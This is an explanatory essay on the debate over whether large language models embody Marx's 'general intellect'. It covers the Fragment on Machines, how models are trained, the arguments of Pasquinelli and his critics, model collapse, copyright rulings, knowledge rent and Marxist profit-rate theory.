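# Large language models as Marx's general intellect: the debate since ChatGPT

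## What did Marx mean by the general intellect?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, philosophers, economists and political writers have argued that large language models, the AI systems behind such chatbots, realize Karl Marx's idea of the "general intellect", a society's shared knowledge once it has become a force of production. On this view, a few firms have taken what people collectively know and turned it into a machine that those firms now own.

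The idea of the general intellect comes from one sentence that Marx wrote in London in 1858, and from the twenty or so pages around it. These pages are part of the *Grundrisse* ("outlines"), seven notebooks in which Marx worked out his economics for himself, almost ten years before he published *Capital*. Later editors titled them *The Fragment on Machines*. They are rough and repetitive, and Marx uses some terms without explaining them. The terms are easier to follow with a cotton mill as an example.

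### Dead and living labour in a spinning mill

A mill owner in the 1850s might buy a self-acting mule, a machine that draws out cotton and twists it into yarn on hundreds of spindles at once. The mule is fixed capital, a durable means of production that stays in the mill when the yarn leaves. The worker who walks alongside it and joins broken threads performs living labour, which is work being done now. The mule also contains the past work of the mechanics who built it and the miners who dug the ore. Marx called this stored work objectified labour in the notebooks and dead labour in *Capital*.

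The dead labour in a machine enters the value of the yarn a little at a time. Elsewhere in the *Grundrisse* Marx supposes a machine worth £1,000 that wears out in five years, so £200 of its value passes into the product each year. The mill recovers the full value of the cotton whenever it sells a batch of yarn. In Marx's theory the machine adds no more value than it loses. New value comes only from living labour, and the owner's profit comes from surplus value, the part of that new value which workers produce beyond what they receive in wages. A machine is still profitable because it lets workers produce the equivalent of their wages in less of the day, so they spend more of the day producing surplus value for the owner.

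### The argument of the Fragment

Marx starts by observing that nature builds no machines. He calls locomotives, telegraphs and self-acting mules "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". The growth of fixed capital therefore indicates, he argues, how far social knowledge has become "a direct force of production" and how far the conditions of social life have come under the control of "the general intellect". Marx wrote the phrase "general intellect" in English in a German text.

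Marx described two ways that knowledge gets into machines. Scientists can apply mechanics and chemistry directly, and in mature industry "invention then becomes a business". But Marx thought most machines had come from the division of labour, which breaks a craft into simpler and simpler motions until a mechanism can take them over. Either way, the knowledge ends up in machines that the capitalist owns. Workers meet it as an "alien power", and capital appropriates the general progress of society "free of charge".

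Marx argues that as machinery spreads, the worker stops carrying out production directly and stands beside it as its "watchman and regulator". Output then depends less on hours worked than on the state of science and technology, and Marx sees a "monstrous disproportion" between the time worked and the product. Hours become a poor measure of wealth, but wealth is still measured in hours under capitalism because profit consists of unpaid hours. Marx calls capital "the moving contradiction" because each owner tries to cut labour time to a minimum, within a system where only labour time counts as value.

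Marx expected the contradiction to break capitalism. Once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, he argued, labour time must cease to be its measure, and "production based on exchange value breaks down". In the society that follows, people would measure wealth by free time.

Two remarks in the same pages complicate that forecast. Marx writes that machinery would stay useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would keep its uses if it stopped being money. He also writes that the mass of workers "must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour", which suggests that the breakdown would not be wholly automatic. He does not say how they would do this.

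### Where the phrase came from

Marx never published the notebooks. A Moscow press first published them in 1939, and a complete English translation appeared in 1973. By then Italian Marxists had already made these particular pages famous. In 1964 *Quaderni Rossi*, the journal of the workerist movement, printed them in Renato Solmi's translation as "Frammento sulle macchine", the source of the English title. After 1989 the movement's heirs returned to them to describe an economy of computers and knowledge work. One of these heirs, the philosopher Paolo Virno, saw the general intellect in living people more than in machines.

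Pasquinelli (2019), in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, traces Marx's use of the English phrase to the "March of Intellect", a British campaign of the 1820s for educating the lower classes. The industrialist and socialist Robert Owen launched the slogan in a letter to *The Times* in 1824. Four years later *The London Magazine* praised the progress of "the general intellect of the country", and the cartoonist William Heath drew the campaign as a giant automaton with a steam engine for a belly and a head made of books.

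The closest source Pasquinelli finds is an 1824 book by another socialist, William Thompson, who used the phrase "general intellect" and argued that knowledge can be separated from labour and used against it. Marx quotes that argument in a footnote to *Capital*. Marx names no source beside the phrase, so the case is circumstantial, but it is a good one. A few pages later in the notebook, Marx copies out a complaint by Owen about "soulless mechanism" in British factories.

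Thompson and his contemporary Thomas Hodgskin wrote a good deal about mental labour, but *Capital* has no such category. According to Pasquinelli, Marx replaced it with the collective worker (*Gesamtarbeiter*), the combined workforce of a factory treated as one producer. Pasquinelli argues that Marx distrusted talk of mental labour because it flattered the gifted inventor and the skilled artisan at the expense of everyone else. Marx preferred an idea from Charles Babbage, the designer of calculating engines, that a new machine copies a division of labour that already exists among workers. If so, the intelligence in a machine comes from the way many people cooperate, much of it unplanned, and not from any one person's mind. Pasquinelli applied this idea to "corporate AI" three years before ChatGPT.

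### Was the passage a mistake?

Some Marxists think that anyone who builds on the Fragment is relying on a draft Marx discarded. In *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, the German Marx scholar Michael Heinrich (2013) treats the prediction as a chain of four inferences and finds a fault in each: direct labour dwindles, so knowledge replaces it as the great source of wealth, so labour time no longer measures wealth, so capitalism collapses.

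Owners buy a machine to replace workers only if the value it passes on to the product is smaller than the wages it saves, which limits how many workers they replace. By Marx's figures, the £1,000 machine has to save more than £200 a year in wages to be worth buying.

The next two inferences depend on an ambiguity in the word "wealth". If wealth means useful things, direct labour was never its one great source, because soil and tools always contributed too. If wealth means value, the relevant labour in Marx's mature theory is abstract labour, meaning work of every kind, treated as interchangeable because its products exchange for one another. Marx later distinguished this from concrete labour, the particular activity of spinning or weaving, but had not yet done so clearly in early 1858. The work stored in the mule counts as abstract labour just as the minder's does, so a mill with more mules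 and fewer minders gives no reason to stop measuring value in labour time. Heinrich points out that Marx never explained why a difficulty in measuring value should make production collapse.

On this account, Marx in 1858 lacked a developed theory of relative surplus value. Say that mill hands work twelve hours and need six of them to produce the equivalent of their wages. If better machinery makes food and clothing cheaper, five hours may be enough, and the owners gain a seventh unpaid hour without lengthening the day. Owners can willingly reduce the labour in each pound of yarn because they care about the surplus they can realise by selling it, not its total value. In *Capital*, the contradiction that was supposed to destroy capitalism has become only a riddle, which Marx solves in a sentence. The eighteenth-century economist François Quesnay had asked why people interested only in exchange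 value keep trying to lower it. Heinrich attributes Marx's earlier error partly to the world economic crisis of 1857–58, during which he was writing. Marx hoped it would lead to revolution, but the crisis soon passed and left capitalism stronger.

Martin Spence, a former trade union official, argues in *Marx against Marx* (*tripleC*, 2019) that the passage's main theme is fixed capital, and that "general intellect" is one of several loose names for the knowledge fixed capital absorbs. He says every society has a general intellect of some sort, but machinery able to absorb and mobilise it was new in Marx's day. The term "force of production" is also less significant than it seems, because Marx applied it in these notebooks to labour, science, industry and much else.

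Spence also finds the passage out of step with Marx's other work. It treats value as made entirely in production and ignores the sale of the goods. It also lacks the detail of the long chapter on machinery in *Capital*, which names industries, dates and laws, and describes women and children replacing skilled men. In letters and newspaper articles from the same month, Marx attributed the actual crisis to trade, money and debt. Spence concludes that the Fragment was a failed private thought experiment. That is a conjecture about Marx's purpose, and it is hard to reconcile with Heinrich's view that Marx really expected a collapse.

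Defenders of the passage mostly drop the prediction of collapse but keep the concept of the general intellect. Wolfgang Fritz Haug, in a dictionary entry available as the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *General Intellect* (2024), reads the passage as a study of tendencies, in which Marx looked in the industry around him for signs of what might become possible. Haug observes that the worker as watchman and regulator hardly existed in 1858, because the role presupposes automatic control with feedback, and that computers have since made the description far more accurate. He also mentions a double line in the manuscript's margin beside the passage, which suggests that someone considered it important. But he is critical of the Italian writers who turned the two words into a slogan.

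In *The 'General Intellect' in the Grundrisse and Beyond*, Tony Smith (2013) concedes that Marx confused value with wealth in the sentence about labour time. But he criticises Virno and the economist Carlo Vercellone (2007), who used the general intellect to identify what is new in a knowledge-based "cognitive capitalism" and both concluded that Marx's theory of value had become obsolete. Smith replies that the theory was never meant to measure how much each factor contributes to wealth. He argues that capital has always relied partly on "free gifts" such as fertile soil, unpaid care work and publicly funded science, and that the general intellect is another. It also includes the unwritten knowledge that ordinary workers gain from experience.

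Heinrich and Smith agree about which part of the text is weakest, and a claim about AI cannot rely on it. Writers cannot cite Marx as the authority for arguing that language models embody the general intellect, that labour time will therefore stop measuring value, and that capitalism will end, because he had a better theory in *Capital*, in which machines that save labour raise surplus value. (Most economists outside Marxism reject the labour theory of value, so for them the contradiction never arises.) The descriptive half of the passage holds up much better. *Capital* repeats it, saying that large-scale industry separates science from labour and "presses it into the service of capital". Spence's objection does not refute that half, but it does make the AI claim harder to state well. If every society has its general intellect, pointing out that a model contains a great deal of human knowledge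 is not enough, because a library does too. The claim has to be about what the machine does with the knowledge and who owns the machine.

### How a language model is made

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. Its developers assemble a corpus of web pages, books, articles, computer code and other text, and split it into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. In the first stage of training, the model is given a stretch of this text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the weights reflect many regularities of grammar, fact, style and reasoning in what people have written. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, but the weights are not a copy of the corpus.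 At this point the model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on human feedback. People write sample answers and judge which of two outputs is better, and the training shifts the weights towards the kind of output they prefer. Developers also train the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass a series of tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, and the training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones, including methods that appear nowhere in the corpus.

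## Is a language model the general intellect turned into a machine?

Writers who call language models the general intellect made real usually claim that developers make a model out of knowledge that a great many people produced together, that the weights store this knowledge, and that the stored knowledge now does productive work. Marx's concept requires all three. In his notebook, he describes "general social knowledge" that exists as "the power of knowledge, objectified" and has become "a direct force of production".

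The three do not always occur together. A library stores social knowledge, but nobody uses that knowledge until they read the books. Nurses on an experienced ward use shared knowledge every day and keep most of it in their heads.

### Whose knowledge is in the model?

The claim about source is the least disputed, and it does not depend on Marx. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is in effect dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers.

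It is less clear whether this knowledge is "general". In *Veliki jezikovni modeli in obči intelekt* ("Large language models and general intellect"), Kuhar (2025) points out that ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek answer the same question from different ideological positions, so each seems to carry the knowledge of a particular society. A corpus of text also contains little of the unwritten workplace knowledge that Tony Smith counts as part of the general intellect.

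### Pasquinelli's theory of AI

Without an internet connection, a language model can still explain how a spinning mule works, so its weights must hold something of what people have written about mules. It is harder to say whether this resembles the knowledge built into the machine itself. Pasquinelli has given the fullest answer. *The Automation of General Intelligence* (2023), the conclusion of his book *The Eye of the Master*, extends to AI Babbage's idea that machines copy an existing division of labour.

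Pasquinelli begins his history with the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony, who divided the calculation of logarithm tables among people working by hand. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to take over their procedure. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the Perceptron, an early neural network for recognising visual patterns, using statistical methods that psychologists had used to score mental tests. Such a network learns that a certain arrangement of pixels counts as the letter A, which is a social convention and not a truth of logic. In *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence*, an essay from mid-2024 or later, Pasquinelli calls this kind of intelligence "sociomorphic", or shaped like society.

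Large language models learn conventions from almost everything people write about. A loom embodies one fixed division of labour, whereas a single trained model can translate, write code and answer questions. Pasquinelli calls this "the automation of automation", because training finds the pattern that an engineer once had to design into the machine. In 2023 he described large models as "the closest approximation" of a mechanised general intellect. He dropped that qualification in a later essay, writing that AI mechanises the general intellect "for the first time" in a collective form. In his Deutscher Memorial Prize lecture of November 2025, *Vectors for Workers*, he argued that the global division of labour constitutes AI.

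The theory explains well how a machine can translate without anyone programming the rules of grammar into it, because the conventions are in the record and training extracts them. The step from conventions to the division of labour is weaker. In Babbage's account, somebody breaks a job into simple operations before a machine takes it over. Developers trained language models on finished letters without first breaking letter-writing into operations. Pasquinelli makes the connection by broadening the term, writing that "all knowledge is a division of labour at large", but that definition is so broad that a library also encodes the division of labour.

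The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to work that someone divided into small tasks before the machine learned from it. ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped launch modern AI, relied on workers who did small repetitive tasks online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. The people who compare pairs of chatbot answers do similar work. Pasquinelli (2026) also words the claim more carefully in *Machine, organism and language*, saying that AI automates the "relational structures" that cooperation and culture have left behind in texts and images.

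Pasquinelli also worries that comparing AI with people makes it the standard for judging them, so that whatever a model can do stops counting as a skill. In 2023, for example, the OECD compared GPT's performance with that of 15-year-olds on its PISA school tests. This worry is about how institutions use models, so it could be justified whatever the weights contain.

### Knowledge without understanding

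Kuhar accepts Pasquinelli's theory and argues that the knowledge the machines are taking over is the general intellect in Marx's sense. This knowledge is general because of how people produce it, since it has no single author and grows out of cooperation at work. Kuhar distinguishes it from an individual's capacity to think and from public knowledge as Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel understood it. For Kant, knowledge is general because it is valid for everyone, and a solitary scholar can produce it. Hegel tied it to institutions, above all the state. Kant called the reasoning people do in their jobs the "private" use of reason, since a clergyman, for example, has to follow the doctrines of his church. Kuhar observes that Marx locates the general intellect in this supposedly private sphere.

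Kuhar concludes that language models automate the labour of perception, meaning pattern recognition, as well as social relations, including racial and gender stereotypes. Perception is a good description of what the Perceptron did but a poor one for a system that writes working programs.

In *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication* (2025), Nieto avoids attributing any intelligence to the machine, drawing instead on the sociologist Elena Esposito. For Esposito, communication succeeds when the receiver finds it meaningful, whatever the sender understood. A language model can therefore take part in communication by recombining the words of anonymous authors, while the reader supplies the meaning. Nieto connects this with the young Marx's "humanization of nature", the process by which people see their own powers realised in the things they make.

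Chen Junkun, of Fudan University's Institute of Marxism Studies, goes much further. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence* (2025), Chen calls AI the "contemporary objectified form" of the general intellect, which on this reading never belonged to humans alone. But Chen also notes that AI has no body, and that human intelligence may depend on having one. The paper also cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Chen concedes that a machine might likewise behave intelligently without possessing general intellect.

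A language model counts as objectified knowledge in Marx's sense whether or not it understands anything. Marx counted the self-acting mule as objectified knowledge, though it does not understand spinning. He required only that people's knowledge shape what the machine does, and a language model meets that requirement.

### Virno's objection and Chen's reply

In a 2001 dictionary entry, Paolo Virno criticised Marx for identifying the general intellect entirely with fixed capital and missing how it appears in living labour. One of his examples was Fiat's factory at Melfi in southern Italy, where production relied on workers talking to one another and acting together. Virno took the phrase literally to mean "intellect in general", the power to think rather than products of thought such as a book or an algebraic formula. It consists of language, memory, abstraction and the dispositions to learn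 and to reflect on oneself. Everybody has these, so his typical example is a speaker rather than a scientist. He wrote that such abilities "cannot be objectified in machinery".

Chen replies that intelligent machines now reproduce the activities Virno reserved for humans. Chen defines the general intellect by the same list of faculties, almost in Virno's words, but the two disagree about whether it can exist outside people.

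Language models now do some of what Virno said machines cannot do. They hold conversations, learn a new notation from a few examples, and produce sentences that nobody has written before. Virno had treated such "contingent and unrepeatable statements" as the mark of a living speaker. But he also argued that the general intellect is inseparable from people's dealings with one another, and Chen's reply does not refute that. If a model learns to write a shift report, the workers at Melfi can still talk among themselves, and they still know things about the production line that the report leaves out. A language model can therefore be an objectified form of the general intellect without being the whole of it.

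### Is a model an average of what people wrote?

Pasquinelli describes AI as "a statistical model of the average human being", with the extremes removed. Kuhar writes that language models create no new knowledge and only rearrange what already exists. If they are right, a language model is more like a convenient library than the science Marx saw at work in industry.

Even after only the first stage of training, a model bases each prediction on the text that comes before it, so its output is not an average. It continues a physics paper as physics and a horoscope as a horoscope, whereas an average of the two would be nonsense. Kuhar notes that a chatbot also sometimes picks less probable words, because always choosing the most likely one would make the text monotonous. The complaint still has some merit, because Farrell and colleagues observe that models tend to be most accurate in situations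 common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, which could make culture more uniform.

Training on tasks with checkable answers departs much further from averaging. If a model attempts a hard problem a hundred times, it might give the same wrong answer most of the time and the right answer only once. An average would favour the wrong answer, but training reinforces the one success, so a rare method can become the model's usual one.

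By 2026 models were settling famous questions that no mathematician had answered. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026).

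No corpus contained these results, so Kuhar's claim is false as it stands. Even if the models only recombined known mathematics, Erdős also worked that way. The results are compatible with Marx's concept, which always included scientific discovery. They do complicate the claim about source, because some of what these models can do comes from trial and error against a checker rather than from any human author. People still posed the problems and built up the mathematics that the proofs use.

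They also give Virno some support. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said the real goal of mathematics is understanding. If so, a machine's proof becomes social knowledge only once people have understood it.

### Are the models collapsing?

In his 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli said that language models were "increasingly struggling to generate consistent outputs" because of model collapse, the decline of models trained on the output of other models. He argued that fresh human writing becomes scarce as AI text fills the web, and that the machines therefore still depend on living labour.

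He cites an experiment by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained a small language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, then had it generate a replacement for that dataset. They trained the next model on the replacement and repeated the cycle. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

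When language models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare content disappears first. A phrase that occurs in one sentence in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand sentences. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample has no basis for producing it, so the phrase will also be missing from the next model's training data.

The collapse depends on discarding the human text. When the same team kept a tenth of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In linear regression, the simplest case they analysed, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so ten generations produce ten times the error. If each generation's output is added to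 the earlier data instead, the error grows by a factor of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models. The web is closer to accumulation than to replacement, since most old pages stay up when new ones appear. However, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found in their theoretical analysis that even one per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

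Pasquinelli said the models were getting worse, but they have kept improving, and within a year they were much better. The evaluation organisation METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's records of how badly its models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own computer code. That error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Because the text is code, the figures cannot show whether the models' prose is losing variety, which the 2024 experiment suggests would happen first.

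### From a store of knowledge to a force of production

The claim about function depends on what kind of technology a language model is. Farrell and colleagues class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. They compare a model to a market price, which condenses what countless buyers and sellers know into one number that strangers can act on without knowing the details. The summary is "lossy", meaning that nobody can recover the original from it. They agree with Pasquinelli that a model condenses a collective product and is not an artificial person. But they expect its effects to differ markedly from those of steam power. Marx's examples of objectified knowledge were locomotives and self-acting mules, and a mule does the spinning itself, whereas a price helps someone decide what to do.

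The price was a fair comparison when the article appeared in *Science* in March 2025. People mostly used models to produce text, and the article argued that more data and computing power would not turn models into agents. At that time the best models had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. A system that takes an instruction and returns days' worth of programming is closer to the mule. Someone still sets the task and checks the result, much like Marx's watchman and regulator. The evidence is best for software and mathematics, where success is easy to check, and a model that finishes half its tasks still leaves people plenty to do.

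The spinning mule Marx described worked for the mill owner. Nieto argues that putting human abilities into objects is not alienating in itself, but becomes so when private owners take control of the result.

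## Who owns the knowledge in the models, and who profits from it?

The case against private ownership of language models has four steps. Very large numbers of people write text, few of them with AI in mind. AI firms copy the text, mostly without paying for it. They train models on it and keep the weights of the best ones private. They then sell access by the token, including to some of the people who wrote the text.

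These steps are broadly accurate, but critics disagree about what they describe. Some call it the enclosure of a commons, after the fencing of English village land. Others call it rent, because the firms collect money for access to knowledge they did not create. It might also be ordinary capitalist profit, which in Marx's theory comes from the surplus value that employees produce. The remedy depends on which it is, because a government can reopen an enclosed commons and competition can reduce a rent, but neither would end ordinary profit.

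### What have the firms enclosed?

In *Artificial intelligence as the common*, Aykutalp and Çelik (2026) distinguish AI as a shared inheritance of research and know-how from commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which enclose that inheritance with closed algorithms and paid memberships. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* uses stronger language, referring to "the theft by AI of all past intellectual labor".

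Theft and enclosure normally leave somebody without the thing taken, as villagers lost their grazing when a landowner fenced a common. But when a firm copies a novel, the author still has it and readers can still buy it. Aykutalp and Çelik accept that knowledge differs from pasture in this way, since it grows as people share it.

The firms have enclosed the weights. Nobody had these before, so nobody has lost them, but outsiders cannot access them. As Scientific American explains, customers can talk to GPT or Claude through an app without possessing the model. Developers copied material without asking, yet their terms of service commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the output. The comparison with the enclosure of land fits some of the sources better. Reddit, whose users write its posts for free, began charging for bulk access in 2023 and agreed the next year to license the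 posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year.

Models also widen access to knowledge, which is the opposite of enclosing it. *Marx's technosphere and the AI powered transition to postcapitalism*, a blog essay from January 2026, points out that copyright already locked up much of the world's knowledge. It compares AI to Robin Hood because AI takes protected knowledge and passes it on to anyone who pays a user fee. A student without a university library gains from this. But the firm sets the fee and can withdraw the model whenever it likes, so the enclosure account is still right about who controls access.

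Courts began to rule on the copying in 2025. In California, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits without payment, but that Anthropic's library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that authors with better evidence of harm to the market for their books could often win. European courts considered whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image model were not, because they store none of the pictures. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, which they could reproduce. All of these were trial courts, and none gave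 authors a share in a model.

### Are the firms collecting rent?

Pasquinelli gives the most ambitious version of the rent account in his 2025 lecture. He calls a trained model "vector capital", after the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it, and says its owners collect a "knowledge rent". This rent comes from concentrating collective knowledge in one model faster than competitors can, rather than from the patents and copyright that earlier technology monopolies relied on.

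Pasquinelli defines vector capital as the ratio between the number of weights in a model and the size of its dataset, and treats it as a measure of how far living knowledge has become machine knowledge. The ratio is a poor measure of either knowledge or value. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was the better model, although its ratio was about a twelfth of GPT-3's.

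His description of the rent as "differential", a term from the economics of farmland, is more useful. If the price of wheat has to cover the costs of the worst field in use, the owner of a better field can charge a tenant for the difference in costs. Similarly, the owner of the best model can charge more than a competitor whose model is six months behind, as long as the lead lasts.

Other writers, including the economists Yanis Varoufakis and Cédric Durand, think a rent-based order they call techno-feudalism has replaced capitalism. Varoufakis argues that owners of "cloud capital" such as Amazon and Apple charge other capitalists for access to customers, as lords once charged peasants for access to land. He calls the users who supply data for free "cloud serfs". Huang Dan (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Question of "General Intellect"*, rejects the comparison. Huang argues that feudal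 lords took rent by political and legal force, whereas platforms take it through the market, as capitalist landlords always have. Lords also had little to do with production, while Amazon builds warehouses and data centres and has to keep investing to stay ahead. Huang concludes that platforms earn both rent and profit.

Huang keeps one idea from the theory, that the rent depends on scarcity the firms create. Unlike land, which is naturally scarce, data, software and patents become scarce only when a firm gains exclusive control of them. Huang calls this the privatisation of the general intellect. Training a language model on public text is the latest case.

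If so, the rent should shrink when somebody gives the knowledge away. The Chinese firm DeepSeek provided a test in January 2025 by releasing the weights of its R1 model, which came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning tasks. DeepSeek kept its training data and code to itself, as Truthdig's *Toward a People's AI* points out, so outsiders can run the model but can't fully study how it was made. The best open-weight models are still Chinese, and are some months behind the best closed ones.

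Knowledge also spreads from closed models to other developers' models. Martens (2025), an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes how developers can collect step-by-step answers from a large "teacher" model and train a smaller "student" on them. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that competitors had largely matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

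Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. A monopolist of collective knowledge would have no reason to pass on such savings. The figures fit differential rent much better, because they measure the price of matching an old score, and buyers still pay extra for the newest models.

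### Is knowledge the scarce asset?

Any number of people can hold the same weights without depriving anyone else of them, but running them takes processor time and electricity for every token. The technosphere essay calls AI a public good with almost no marginal cost, which is nearly true of copying the weights but not of using them. Someone who downloads a large open-weight model still needs to own or rent expensive hardware to run it.

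If anyone is collecting a large and secure rent at the moment, it is probably Nvidia, which sells 80 to 90 per cent of specialised AI chips and began 2026 as the most valuable company in the world. According to Janata Weekly, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $150 billion on capital investment in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned $650 billion for the year, a figure they have since raised. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

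This weakens the claim that the firms' power comes from owning what everybody knows. Competitors can scrape much of the same web, but few can afford the data centres. Aykutalp and Çelik quote the Italian theorist Gigi Roggero's remark that capitalism can give up private property but never "command and control". A cloud company could publish all its model weights and still decide who can run a large model and on what terms.

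The surplus value account also explains more than its critics acknowledge. AI firms employ engineers, and their contractors employ people to label data. Janata Weekly notes that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour in 2022 labelling toxic text to make ChatGPT safer. These workforces look small relative to the income involved, but in Marx's theory a firm's profit does not have to come from its own employees. Capital moves towards higher returns until profit rates even out, so industries that rely heavily on machines gain surplus value produced by workers elsewhere. High income from few workers therefore does not prove that a firm is collecting rent. A return that stays above average because others cannot enter the market is better evidence.

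### Is labour time losing its importance?

The technosphere essay takes AI as a sign that labour time is ceasing to measure wealth, as Marx predicted in 1858. It argues that value now depends more on society's stock of knowledge than on each worker's surplus labour, and that a gradual, peaceful transition to a post-capitalist society is possible. It also says the Fragment does not mention class conflict, although the essay itself quotes Marx's line about workers appropriating their own surplus labour.

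In Marx's later theory, a product gets cheaper when machines reduce the labour needed to make it, and AI output has become cheaper. A fall in the labour needed for a task therefore does not show that labour time has stopped mattering. It is harder to say what happens to profit when machines replace workers across the whole economy.

Marx wrote the rate of profit as s/(c+v), where s is surplus value, c is constant capital (the money spent on machinery and materials) and v is variable capital (the money spent on wages). Suppose each unit stands for an hour of labour.

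| | c | v | s | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Fewer workers, half the day unpaid | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Fewer workers, surplus value unchanged | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50% |
| Fewer workers, cheaper machines | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40% |

Before automation, people work 100 hours, half of them unpaid. In the second row they work only 40, again half unpaid, and the rate of profit falls to 20 per cent. In the third row they work 70 hours, but the goods they live on have become so cheap that 20 of those hours cover their wages, and the rate returns to its original level. In the last row they again work 40 hours, but the machines have become cheaper, as AI has. The formula alone therefore does not imply that the rate must fall. But people who work 40 hours cannot produce more than 40 hours of surplus value, even if they work for nothing, so surplus value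 must approach zero as the hours do.

The economist Branko Milanović starts from this limit in his newsletter article *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*. Jacobin made a version available to its subscribers as *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that full automation would bring the rate of profit to zero and end capitalism, unless a second, labour-intensive sector grew up beside the automated one. His examples of such work include nursing, coaching and good cooking. If the automated sector has 100 of capital and no workers, while the other sector spends 20 on materials and 40 on wages and produces 40 of surplus value, total profit is 40 on a total capital of 160, or 25 per cent. If competition equalises the two sectors' rates of profit, the automated sector receives 25 of the 40 produced by workers in the other sector.

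In a reply beneath the newsletter, a commenter, apparently the Marxist writer Nicolas Villarreal, disputes that capitalism needs wages. The commenter cites the economist Michał Kalecki, who showed that total profits equal what capitalists invest plus what they consume, assuming that workers spend all they earn and leaving out governments and foreign trade. Capitalists could therefore still make money profits after wages had disappeared, by selling to one another. This answers Milanović's point about who would buy the goods, but it does not show where surplus value would come from, because Kalecki's equation does not depend on the labour theory of value.

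### Could a machine produce surplus value?

Marxists usually hold that machines do not create surplus value. The philosopher Elena Louise Lange, as Counterfire reports, argues that robots are means of production like any other machine, since they neither work for a wage nor have to reproduce themselves. Ian Wright, also a Marxist, finds this unsatisfactory because it makes the answer depend on how Marx defined labour. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recounts his observation that people and machines produce things jointly, and that one could just as well calculate a "surplus oil value" or a surplus energy value.

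Wright's alternative is an economic version of the Turing test, which Villarreal (2023) builds on in *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*. An ordinary machine passes on a fixed value because it can do only what its makers designed it to do. People can work harder for the same pay and invent better ways of working. A machine that could do both would behave like variable capital and so could create surplus value. Villarreal calls such devices "artificial universal machines" and guessed that they could appear by 2040.

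These machines would save the profit rate at the workers' expense. They would not need sleep, and would run on electricity and manufactured parts instead of food and housing. As electricity and parts became cheaper, wages could fall further and people would have to work longer to compete. Villarreal also expects owners to lose interest in better specialised machinery, because they could buy more general-purpose labour instead.

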